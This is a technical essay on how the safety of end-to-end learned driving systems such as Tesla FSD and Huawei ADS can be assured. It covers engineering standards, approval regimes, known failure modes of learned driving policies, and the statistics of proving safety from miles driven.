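# Safety assurance for end-to-end learned driving systems: Tesla FSD, Huawei ADS and the limits of black-box validation

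## How learned driving systems work and how cars are approved

An end-to-end driving system uses a neural network, or several trained together, to turn data from a car's sensors into a path for the car to follow or into steering and braking commands. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training sets using examples. Tesla sells one such system, FSD Supervised (called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe since October 2026), in its own cars. Huawei supplies another, Huawei ADS, under the Qiankun brand for cars from several makers.

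Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For conventional car software, much of this work involves engineers writing down what the software must do and other engineers checking the code against those requirements. In an end-to-end system, the driving rules were never written down, so engineers can't check them line by line. Confidence has to come from other evidence, such as mileage, simulation, track tests or crash records. How much confidence this evidence can justify depends partly on how the system works internally, what its maker claims for it and whom the maker has to convince.

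End-to-end learned driving dates from 1989, when a small network called ALVINN learned to steer a vehicle from camera and laser range-finder data. Its camera image was 30 by 32 pixels, and it had 29 hidden units and 46 output units, which indicated how sharply to turn (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). For a long time afterwards, few people worked on the approach. Industry preferred modular systems, which have separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, with defined interfaces between them.

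### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h past parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The car covers about 1.4 metres every tenth of a second and, once the brakes are fully on, needs roughly 12 metres to stop on a dry road. A delay of three tenths of a second before braking therefore adds about four metres to the stopping distance, which may decide whether the car hits the pedestrian.

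A modular system processes the event in the five stages Kapse lists. In the sensing stage, the cameras record the scene, along with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) if the car has them. An engineer can replay the recording and find the frame in which a foot or a shoulder first became visible. The perception stage turns the recording into a list of objects, with an entry such as "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead, moving left, confidence 0.6". The engineer can see when the pedestrian entered the list and whether the software first classified them as part of the van. The prediction stage adds likely paths, including a probability that the pedestrian keeps walking. The planning stage compares possible manoeuvres and picks one, and the engineer can look up the score for hard braking. The control stage converts the chosen manoeuvre into brake pressure, which the engineer can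 compare with what the brakes did.

If the car stopped too late, an engineer can usually work out which part of this chain caused the delay. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 paper, describes the ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as the pipeline's main advantage. However, a mistake early in the chain carries through to the end, and the interfaces between modules discard information. As Kapse notes, a perception module typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. The planner then has no information that a pedestrian was looking at a phone, unless the interface includes a field for it.

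An end-to-end policy receives the same camera frames and outputs a path for the next few seconds, or just the next steering and acceleration command. The layers in between compute numbers, and no particular number has to represent "pedestrian". An engineer can still replay the recording, find exactly when the output began to change, and inspect the values inside the network, but those values have no labels. This makes it hard to tell why a car braked late. The network may have failed to detect the pedestrian, detected the pedestrian but expected them to stop, or learned late braking from drivers who brake late, and each fault needs a different repair.

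The lack of fixed interfaces can also help. Careful drivers slow down beside a parked van in case someone steps out. A network that learns from them may do the same, even though no engineer wrote a rule about vans and the object list doesn't yet contain a pedestrian.

### Learning from drivers and learning from rewards

Most end-to-end policies begin with imitation learning. The developer collects recordings of human driving and pairs each observation (the camera images, the car's speed, the route) with what the driver did next. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its output is close to the driver's. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this as minimising the average of L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ)) over all recorded examples, where oᵢ is an observation, yᵢ the human's action or path, π the policy and L a measure of the gap between the two.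 A well-known weakness of this method is that small errors can compound. If the car drifts slightly from the centre of the lane, its camera images differ from most of those in the recordings, so the policy makes a slightly worse choice and the car drifts further. Yang and colleagues also point out that L can rate two paths as equally close to the human's even though one involves needless hard braking. Hazardous events are also rare in the recordings, which include many uneventful drives past parked vans but very few in which somebody stepped out.

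In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, usually in simulation, and a reward function gives it points for making progress and driving smoothly and takes points away for collisions or leaving the road. Training adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scores well. In driving, this normally refines a policy already trained by imitation, and the developer adds a term to stop the policy from forgetting what it already does well. *World Engine* (2026), a research paper with experiments on Huawei ADS, describes training that maximises the expected reward minus λ times a measure of how far the new policy's choices have moved from those of the imitation-trained one. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to human habits, even where departing from them would earn more reward. The developers write the reward function down, so in principle an outsider could review it. But it shows only what they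 wanted to encourage, and doesn't reveal how the trained policy will weigh a pedestrian's safety margin against progress in a street it has never seen, because that depends on the learned weights.

### One network, or several that train together

The term "end-to-end" covers very different designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as end-to-end when training optimises the whole mapping from driving inputs to a driving action, path or plan. On this definition, the system may contain recognisable parts. UniAD, an influential research design from 2023, has components for detecting and tracking objects, mapping lanes, predicting motion and planning, but it qualifies because they are trained together towards the final plan. At the other extreme, some networks turn images into controls with no recognisable parts in between.

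Many designs fall between these, with a network that produces a plan and also reports objects or lanes as a side task. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, a 2026 paper, notes that developers add such auxiliary tasks to improve robustness and interpretability. An engineer may then again have an entry reading "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead" for the pedestrian behind the van. This entry is weaker evidence than it would be in a modular system, where the planner's only source is the object list, so a pedestrian missing from the list is missing from the plan. In a jointly trained system, the planner usually draws on the network's internal values, and the object list is a separate output computed from the same values. The plan may therefore ignore a pedestrian who is on the list or respond to one missing from it.

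### What Tesla and Huawei have published

Most of what Tesla has made public about the present design comes from conference talks by its vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), he said the company had moved some years earlier from an explicit modular approach to a single large network that takes in pixels and other sensor data and produces the next action. Tesla gave up the modular version, which was easier to debug, partly because engineers could not code human preferences such as how early to brake for an obstacle, which varies with speed and situation. The interface between perception and planning also lost information. The network can still report objects, traffic lights and road edges on request and answer questions in plain language, but Elluswamy described these outputs as auxiliary to the control actions. He also showed a case similar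 to the one above. An earlier version had passed too close to a pedestrian, and in a simulated replay a newer network began to move over as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a car.

Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, listed the network's inputs as camera video, maps and navigation, the car's own motion and audio. To convey the scale, he assumed seven five-megapixel cameras and 30 seconds of history, though he said these were not the exact settings. That comes to roughly two billion units of input, which the network must reduce to two outputs, the next steering and the next acceleration. Each car has two of Tesla's own chips with separate power supplies. Both hold a copy of the networks and check each other, and either can drive if the other fails. This protects against a broken chip, but much less against a mistake in what the network has learned,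 since two copies of the same network will tend to make the same mistake.

FSD Supervised relies only on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and at that point introduced software meant to detect when glare, fog or similar conditions had degraded the cameras' view, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a defect-investigation summary from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

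Huawei divides ADS 5, the current generation of its system, between the data centre and the car. Its product page calls the data-centre part World Engine, which generates traffic situations and trains the driving policy in them, and the in-car part World Action Model, which drives. Gasgoo's *Who Is Paving the Way for L3 Scaling?*, a trade-press report on the April 2026 launch, adds that the other road users in the simulation used to follow preset rules and now make learned decisions. It also describes a "safety risk field" in the car, a kind of heat map of danger that guides defensive driving. Neither Huawei's page nor Gasgoo's report explains whether this map is part of the trained policy or a separate check on it, which is an important difference for assurance. Huawei also rejects using a language model as a middle step. Its executive Richard Jin told the business site KrASIA that Huawei's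 approach turns sensor data directly into driving actions.

The most detailed account is the *World Engine* paper, which shares its name with the cloud half of the product. It describes a development version in which one model takes sensor data and passes a path to a control module. The vehicles that supplied the training data carried ten cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Imitation learning used about 80,000 hours of driving, cut into more than 10 million clips. Reinforcement learning then used a million generated clips mixed with five million ordinary ones. The paper also describes a smaller research model, with 58.3 million weights, trained on public data. It retains outputs for tracked objects and for the map, and plans by choosing the best path from a fixed list. *World Engine* presents this model as a faithful abstraction of the industrial system but does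 not say which of these features the two share.

Sensors vary between cars with Huawei ADS. Internet Info Agency's *Huawei Qiankun Unveils ADS 5 Roadmap* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists three versions of the system (SE, Pro and Max) and several kinds of lidar and radar. Test results from a car with one set of sensors may not hold for a car with another. Gasgoo reports that Jin has called combining different sensors "a necessary condition" for safe autonomous driving, which directly contradicts Tesla's position.

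Neither Tesla nor Huawei has released the weights or training data of the system it sells. In its talks, Tesla has not given the network's size, a breakdown of the data or the reward function, or said how much hand-written code still lies between the network's output and the brakes. It is also unclear how much of this code Huawei uses. *World Engine* reports road tests in which the model drove a car in development mode with "minimal post-processing". This wording suggests that customers' cars have more post-processing, which the paper does not describe.

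### Who is responsible for the driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, provides the standard vocabulary for driving automation. It defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human must supervise constantly and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task and the human need not watch. A Level 3 system may prompt the person in the driving seat to take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe state by itself, and a Level 5 system must do so anywhere a human could drive. Levels 3 and 4 apply only within an operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the maker intends the system to work).

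FSD Supervised and the version of Huawei ADS that customers now have are both Level 2 systems. Huawei's page carries the headline "Engineered for Autonomous Driving", but a notice at the bottom says that the product is currently an assisted driving feature and that the driver must remain attentive at all times. The level describes how a maker divides responsibility between the system and the human, and it indicates little about the network itself. Elluswamy told his 2026 audience that Tesla runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and he presented the same general design for those taxis and for customers' cars.

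That division changes what a maker has to show. If a Level 2 car fails to brake for the pedestrian behind the van, the supervising driver is supposed to do it. The safety claim therefore depends on both the policy and an attentive driver, and the evidence has to cover whether drivers keep watching after months of uneventful trips, whether the car detects when they stop, and whether a person could react in the time left. At Level 3 and above, no driver is supervising while the system is driving. The maker has to show that the system handles the pedestrian unaided and that it detects when conditions have moved outside its design domain.

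Recent international rules treat driver assistance and higher levels of automation differently. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems that control steering and speed together, and it emphasizes keeping the driver engaged. For the higher levels, the UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted a new text on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185. The regulation requires systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must have audited safety management for the system's whole life, support their claims with simulation, track tests and road trials, and keep monitoring performance after sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the regulation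 also uses a safety-case approach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the session report, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on such arguments and on monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

### Approval before sale and enforcement after it

Europe, Japan and many other places use type approval, which requires a maker to get permission from a national authority before selling a new type of vehicle or system. A test organisation examines the documents and tests the vehicle, and the authority then decides whether to approve it. Under a 1958 UN agreement, other countries that apply the same UN regulation generally accept the approval. China also requires permission before sale, under its own rules.

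The United States uses self-certification, which means the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets federal safety standards and no agency has to agree first. NHTSA can test cars already on the market, investigate suspected defects and require a recall. In October 2024, for example, it opened an inquiry into how FSD Supervised handles glare, fog and dust after four crash reports, and it moved the inquiry to a more thorough stage in March 2026. NHTSA estimated that the inquiry concerned 2.4 million vehicles already with customers.

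Where approval comes first, a maker without enough evidence of safety has to wait to sell its car. Under self-certification, the car is already on sale while the regulator gathers evidence that something is wrong, and much of that evidence consists of crashes. The regimes also treat retraining differently, although it can alter a policy's behaviour in every situation at once. In a type-approval country, the authority may need to review a change that affects what it approved, whereas an American maker can decide for itself to release the new version. Since the United States does not take part in the 1958 agreement, the UN forum paired Regulation 185 with a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law under either regime. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that this regulation also calls for a safety case covering the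 entire driving task.

### Access, and the standards engineers use

How much an assessor can find out also depends on access. Black-box validation judges a system only by how it responds to inputs, without using its weights, training data or internal signals. For example, an independent organisation might buy a car and test how it responds when a dummy pedestrian moves out from behind a parked van. White-box analysis also uses the system's weights and internal signals. Tesla and Huawei can do this with their own systems, but hardly anyone else can. Regulators usually have partial access. NHTSA's visibility inquiry, for instance, drew on design information and crash analyses that Tesla supplied.

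Engineers at these companies work to published standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard and derive requirements for the parts involved. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian half hidden by a van. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the selection and checking of training data. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, addresses vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but leaves the choice of tests to the maker. Meeting any of these standards does not in itself permit a company to sell a car. ISO 26262, the oldest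 of the four, was developed around systems in which engineers can assign requirements to individual parts, but an end-to-end policy has few parts to which requirements could be assigned.

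## Why component-by-component safety engineering does not fit an end-to-end policy

To argue that car software is safe, engineers conventionally break a claim about the whole car into claims about its parts, then test the parts. The requirement to stop for a red light illustrates both how this method works and where it fails when a single trained policy does the driving.

Engineers begin by listing hazards, such as the car entering a junction on red and hitting crossing traffic. They rate how serious such a crash would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent it. Under ISO 26262, these ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. The engineers then write a safety goal ("the car stops for a red light"), derive requirements from it and assign them to components. The traffic-light detector might have to report the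 colour of the light for the car's own lane from 60 metres away. The planner must end its path before the stop line whenever the reported colour is red, and the brake controller must deliver the braking that the planner requests. Each component has its own tests, and a record links every test to a requirement and every requirement to a hazard.

If the detector, the planner and the brakes each meet their requirement, and the three requirements together imply the safety goal, the car stops. Engineers can also divide a demanding requirement between two independent and dissimilar subsystems, each at a lower integrity level, as *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) still argues by division, splitting the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into claims about requirements,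 testing and monitoring after sale.

### Where the steps fail

The safety goal carries over to an end-to-end policy, and so does the list of hazards, because it describes what the car might do on the road. The list may even grow. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a system trained on rewards might exploit a weakness in its own sensors to avoid a penalty for driving too close to other cars.

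Problems start when engineers try to derive and allocate the smaller requirements, because an end-to-end policy has no traffic-light detector to receive the 60-metre requirement and no separate planner to receive the stop-line rule. Salay and colleagues concluded that the level of individual software units "no longer exists" in such a system. Even if engineers found a group of internal values that responded to red lights, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them. For this reason, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end designs.

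Engineers cannot test an end-to-end policy one component at a time, because it has no separate components. With a hand-written planner, they can bypass the cameras and feed in thousands of combinations of traffic-light colour, distance and speed, each with a known right answer. An end-to-end policy accepts only full sensor input, so every test needs a complete scene.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) estimated how much of ISO 26262's toolkit still applies to learned software, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods (such as reviewing and analysing the software) and about half of the testing methods no longer apply. With a specification but no way to interpret the software, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but 97% of the testing methods do. This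 partly explains why so much of the evidence about end-to-end systems consists of tests.

The last practice to fail is tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. Engineers can't link "stop for a red light" to lines of code, but they can link it to training clips in which cars stop at red lights. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed linking requirements to training data in this way. A reviewer, whose comments appear in the paper's appendix, objected that such a link gives no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirement. The objection is sound, because the link shows that someone considered red lights when choosing the data, but the car may still drive through one.

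In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) argue that ISO 26262, SOTIF, ISO 8800 and UL 4600 all assume engineers can list what might go wrong, and that the best-performing end-to-end policies are the least suited to this kind of analysis. UL 4600 eases the problem by letting a manufacturer choose its tests, but the manufacturer must still argue that its list of hazards is complete enough.

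### No complete specification

The rule "stop for a red light" is incomplete in practice, because the light may govern only the turning lane or a police officer may be waving traffic through. Even measuring compliance requires several definitions. For their experiments with a driving model in *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) counted a painted line as the stop line only if it was the nearest solid line, lay no more than six metres to the side and was within 30 degrees of perpendicular to the car's direction of travel.

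In an end-to-end system, training examples take the place of a written specification. Salay and colleagues note that any such set is necessarily incomplete, so it can't show that the system handles every form of a hazard. Developers who use reinforcement learning can at least write a rule into the reward. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a test of this for red lights, using a learned policy that already received the light's colour as an input. The rate of red-light violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, counting only scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the light. All six of the policy's overall driving scores also fell, and none reflected the improvement because the benchmark's scores don't measure red-light compliance.

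The policy had access to the traffic light's colour, so failing to see it can't explain the remaining violations. A reward encourages a behaviour but lets the policy trade it off against others, whereas a requirement is supposed to hold regardless. After writing down one rule, the developers also had to decide how much other driving performance they were willing to lose for it.

### Learning the wrong cue

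A policy that imitates drivers can learn a cue that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on, but when the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network has already braked. A policy could fail similarly at junctions. If most recorded stops at red lights took place behind other stopping cars, the policy might learn to respond to the brake lights ahead instead of the traffic light. It would then pass many red-light tests but fail when it was first in the queue.

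De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. It compared two policies with the same design, only one of which also received the car's recent path. That policy predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the policies drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and averaged nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although the results varied widely between runs. It probably relied on the car's recent movements instead of the road, because those movements are a good guide to what the driver does next.

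The same kind of fault occurs at red lights. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem". In recordings, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a moment later. A policy can learn from this that low speed means no acceleration, and then fail to set off again. In the paper's simulator tests, the share of trips that failed this way rose as the training data increased from 2 hours to 100. Training the network to also predict the car's speed reduced the problem but did not remove it.

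These results matter for assurance because testers usually check a trained network by measuring its accuracy on recordings held back from training. Those recordings also contain the wrong cue, so a policy that relies on it can score well. To expose the fault, a tester has to separate the cue from the cause, for example by turning the light red while the cars ahead keep moving.

### Outside the training distribution

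A policy may perform much worse outside its training distribution, which is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured this with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a road blocked by hay bales. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the ordinary ones.

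PlanT 2.0, a model that received the true position of every object, scored 100 on a roadworks scene. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, its score fell to 0. Removing the warning sign had a similar effect on another model, TransFuser++. A planner with hand-written rules fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. This comparison favors the rule-based planner, though, because the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new situations and it also received true object positions.

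The test closest to a red light used stop signs partly covered by snow, stickers or other textures. Three of the four strongest models were unaffected. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop infractions in 33% of cases, up from 6%, because it stopped too far from the line. CARLA is only roughly realistic, so these percentages don't carry over to real roads. But the pattern is a problem for any tester, because the models' ordinary driving did not reveal that one relied on cones and another on a sign. Likewise, a policy that stops at thousands of ordinary red lights may depend on some feature that an unusual junction lacks.

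### Retraining and the spread of changes

When engineers change one part of a modular system, they list the parts that use its output, retest those and keep the earlier results for the rest. For example, a new parking planner needs no new red-light tests if no part involved in stopping for red lights uses its output. Training an end-to-end policy on new parking data can alter weights that also affect its behaviour at junctions, so engineers have no equivalent list of what to retest.

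*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the effects of an update spread. The researchers updated two learned planners on seven groups of real driving scenarios, one group at a time, and tested them in simulation. On average, an update to one planner, PlanTF, changed the result from pass to fail or the reverse in 26 to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it had just learned. The pass rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, so it hid most of these changes. Some of the changes were noise, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training) disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

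None of the 24 update sequences in the main experiment measurably improved on the original planner. With the other planner and one update method, training on a group labelled "stationary" raised the average path error on the other six groups by about eight metres. To pass these tests, the car had to avoid at-fault collisions, keep to the road and make some progress. A planner that learned to run red lights during an update would therefore have failed only if it also broke one of those conditions.

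Developers can limit the damage by mixing old data with the new. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes four rounds of extra training aimed at one model's failures. The model's score on the target task rose from 0.390 to 0.796, but its error on the original tasks rose by 41.3%. With 50% replay of the original data, the target score still reached 0.767 and the error rose by only 4.3%. Again, though, an average error doesn't show which behaviours changed.

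Retraining a network on the same data can produce a policy that drives differently. Codevilla and colleagues trained one network twelve times with different random seeds and found that its success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Of two versions they compared closely, one tended to hit other vehicles and the other to stop for no reason. An assessor therefore has good reason to treat a retrained policy as a new system until tests show otherwise. It is also unclear how far a manufacturer can count miles driven by the old policy as evidence for the new one.

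### What objects, lanes and written reasons show

An end-to-end system's auxiliary outputs, and the written explanations some systems generate for their actions, look like substitutes for the missing components. An engineer could test whether the system outputs "red" correctly and link the requirement to that test.

Sudhakar and colleagues trained a driving model to report whether a traffic light applied to the car and what colour it was. Its reports agreed with those of a separate perception system about 95% of the time on whether there was a light and 94% on the colour. The training had little effect on the planned paths. The share of cases in which the planned path crossed the stop line on red, although the human driver had stayed behind it, fell from 7.3% to 6.8%. False stops at green rose from 3.2% to 4.0%. These figures come from an open-loop test, which compares planned paths with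 recorded driving, and they have no error ranges, so the half-point gain may be noise. Sudhakar and colleagues also caution that agreement with the perception system doesn't show that the path depends on the reported colour.

As with the pedestrian behind the van, the planned path need not match what the system reports detecting, and *Fail2Drive* contains mismatches in both directions. TransFuser++ correctly marked a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed. When cars were parked at odd angles, it reported the usual angle but sometimes steered around them.

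Written explanations have the same weakness. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) examines models that write an explanation before they produce a path. The researchers edited the explanation, for example by replacing a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the way was clear, and measured how far the path moved. They compared this with the movement caused by blanking out the cameras. In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning moved the path only about 3% as far as blanking out the cameras did, after allowing for the effect of rewording alone. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as far. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning moved it 14 to 19% as far.

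They also checked whether the models' paths matched their written explanations. When Alpamayo-1.5's explanation described a move to the left or right, its path went that way in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202. But changing AutoVLA's explanations hardly affects where the car goes, so an assessor who checked only whether the two matched would trust the explanations too much.

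*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions such as whether a car that drove through a green light would still have done so if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had no statistical relation to the accuracy of the planned paths.

These outputs are still useful for debugging. If the car runs a red light while the traffic-light output is "green", an engineer has a good idea of where to start looking. Using the outputs in a safety argument requires separate evidence that the driving depends on them, and getting that evidence requires intervening inside the network.

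### The dispute over modular systems

Supporters of end-to-end driving can fairly reply that the modular argument also has a gap, because modern modular systems use learned perception. Salay and colleagues, who favoured keeping the modules, concede that such perception may be impossible to specify. They give the example of recognising a pedestrian. Engineers can state partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, but people seem to learn such categories partly from examples. The traffic-light requirement has the same gap. "Report the colour from 60 metres" specifies the output exactly but doesn't define which patterns of pixels, in glare or rain, amount to a red light. If the detector mistakes a red light for green, the car will drive through it even if the planner works perfectly.

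Hand-written interfaces also reduce performance, since they discard detail and let early mistakes carry through to later modules. Guan and colleagues add that developers may tune a perception module to score well on detection, which is only weakly related to good planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner can't use. In the 2019 tests by Codevilla and colleagues, an end-to-end policy completed 90% of its trips through an empty, unfamiliar town in new weather, while two designs with more modular structure completed 57% and 25%. In dense traffic, all three did badly (24%, 14% and 10%).

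*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) argues for modular designs that combine learning with explicit reasoning. Safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours, and Sifakis says that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. This is a strong argument, but it applies to a learned traffic-light detector as much as to an end-to-end policy.

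Much of this dispute confuses how safe a system is with how easily its safety can be assessed. Better driving in tests is a reason to expect fewer crashes, but it doesn't make the system easier to assess. An end-to-end policy could be safer than a modular one while giving an assessor less evidence to judge it by.

### Which difficulties are peculiar to end-to-end systems

Distribution shift and the side effects of retraining are problems for machine learning in general. PlanT 2.0 failed even though it received exact object positions, and the planners in *ContinualDrive* also worked from lists of objects, as the planner in a modular system would. Causal confusion affects any planner that learns by imitation, whether or not it is a separate module. A hand-written planner avoids it at the planning step because its rule explicitly uses the colour of the traffic light.

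Nobody can fully specify what a red light looks like, whether the system is modular or end-to-end. It is much easier to specify what the car should do at one, and a modular system with a hand-written planner keeps that rule in a form that engineers can read and test. An end-to-end policy leaves both the light's appearance and the car's response unspecified.

End-to-end systems differ in that they have no interface where engineers could contain these problems by checking a rule, stopping the effects of a change from spreading or inserting an independent part. Auxiliary outputs don't provide one. A modular system with a learned planner keeps the interface but gives up the readable rule, so it has only some of the advantage. Whether a written rule still constrains the car's path therefore matters more than whether the system is called modular. A maker can add such a rule to an end-to-end system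 as a runtime check, a separate component that blocks any path across a stop line on red. The check would need its own way of recognising a red light, which in practice would be another trained network.

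## What miles driven can and cannot prove

Mileage is the most direct evidence about an end-to-end system because collecting and analysing it requires neither access to the model's weights nor a list of requirements. Evaluators count failures over the distance driven and calculate the highest failure rate consistent with that count. But fatal crashes are so rare per kilometre that a fleet must drive a very long way before the absence of one is meaningful evidence of a low fatality rate.

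### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a car has the same small probability λ of some event, such as a fatal crash, in each kilometre, and that what happens in one kilometre doesn't affect the next. The probability of driving n kilometres without the event is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give n event-free kilometres less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the event rate after n kilometres without an event.

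A million kilometres driven without an event rule out, at 95% confidence, rates above one event per 333,000 km. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The formula is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles, C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, in this case a death. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so R is 99.9999989% and n is 275 million miles, or about 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

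The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures (35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes), the correction raises the required distance by about 9%.

### Showing an improvement over human drivers

The 275 million miles support only the claim that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody dies. The expected number of deaths over that distance is three for human drivers. For a fleet 20% safer, it is 2.4, and the chance of no deaths is only 9%. Once deaths occur, the assessor has to compare the fleet's death rate with the human rate, and the difference between 2.4 and 3 deaths is much smaller than the ordinary random variation in such small counts.

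The gap in expected deaths grows in proportion to distance, while random variation grows only with its square root, so a long enough drive can eventually distinguish the two rates. Kalra and Paddock calculate the necessary distance as n = λ_f × ((z₁ + z₂)/(λ_h − λ_f))², where λ_h and λ_f are the death rates per mile of human drivers and the fleet. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on how often a fleet that really is safer should pass the test. If half the time is enough, z₂ is zero and the fleet must drive about 5 billion miles, a distance over which the expected number of deaths is 54 for human drivers and 43 for the fleet. Raising the chance of passing to 80% requires 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred-car fleet more than 500 years. If the fleet were only 5% safer than human drivers, the same 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

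*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error matters when a fleet is much safer than humans. For a fleet 90% safer, the approximation gives about 31 million miles, which is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than humans. The 275 million figure comes from an exact formula, so the criticism doesn't affect it, and it has little effect on the 5 billion figure, where the fleet has dozens of deaths.

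Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, which makes their estimates of the required distance too low. The American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a test that takes years could end up showing only that a fleet is safer than drivers were in an earlier decade. But they note that a regulator could accept a weaker claim, such as that the fleet is at most slightly worse than human drivers. If a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers and had to show only that it was no more than 20% worse, their formula would give about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

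### The Dutch record

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised in April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published that June, reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Dividing 24 million by three gives a 95% upper limit of one relevant incident per 8 million km.

For comparison, 759 people died on Dutch roads in 2025, according to Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025*. The latest distance figure, from the agency's *Traffic performance motor vehicles; kilometres, type of vehicle, territory*, is 137.5 billion km for 2024. It can be used for 2025 because distances changed little that year, rising 0.6% for cars and falling 0.7% for commercial vehicles, according to the agency's *CO2 emissions from road traffic fall for the first time since pandemic*.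 This gives one death per 181 million km, or about 5.5 per billion km, close to the average of 5 per billion km for 20 EU countries in the European Transport Safety Council's *Ranking EU Progress on Road Safety* (2026).

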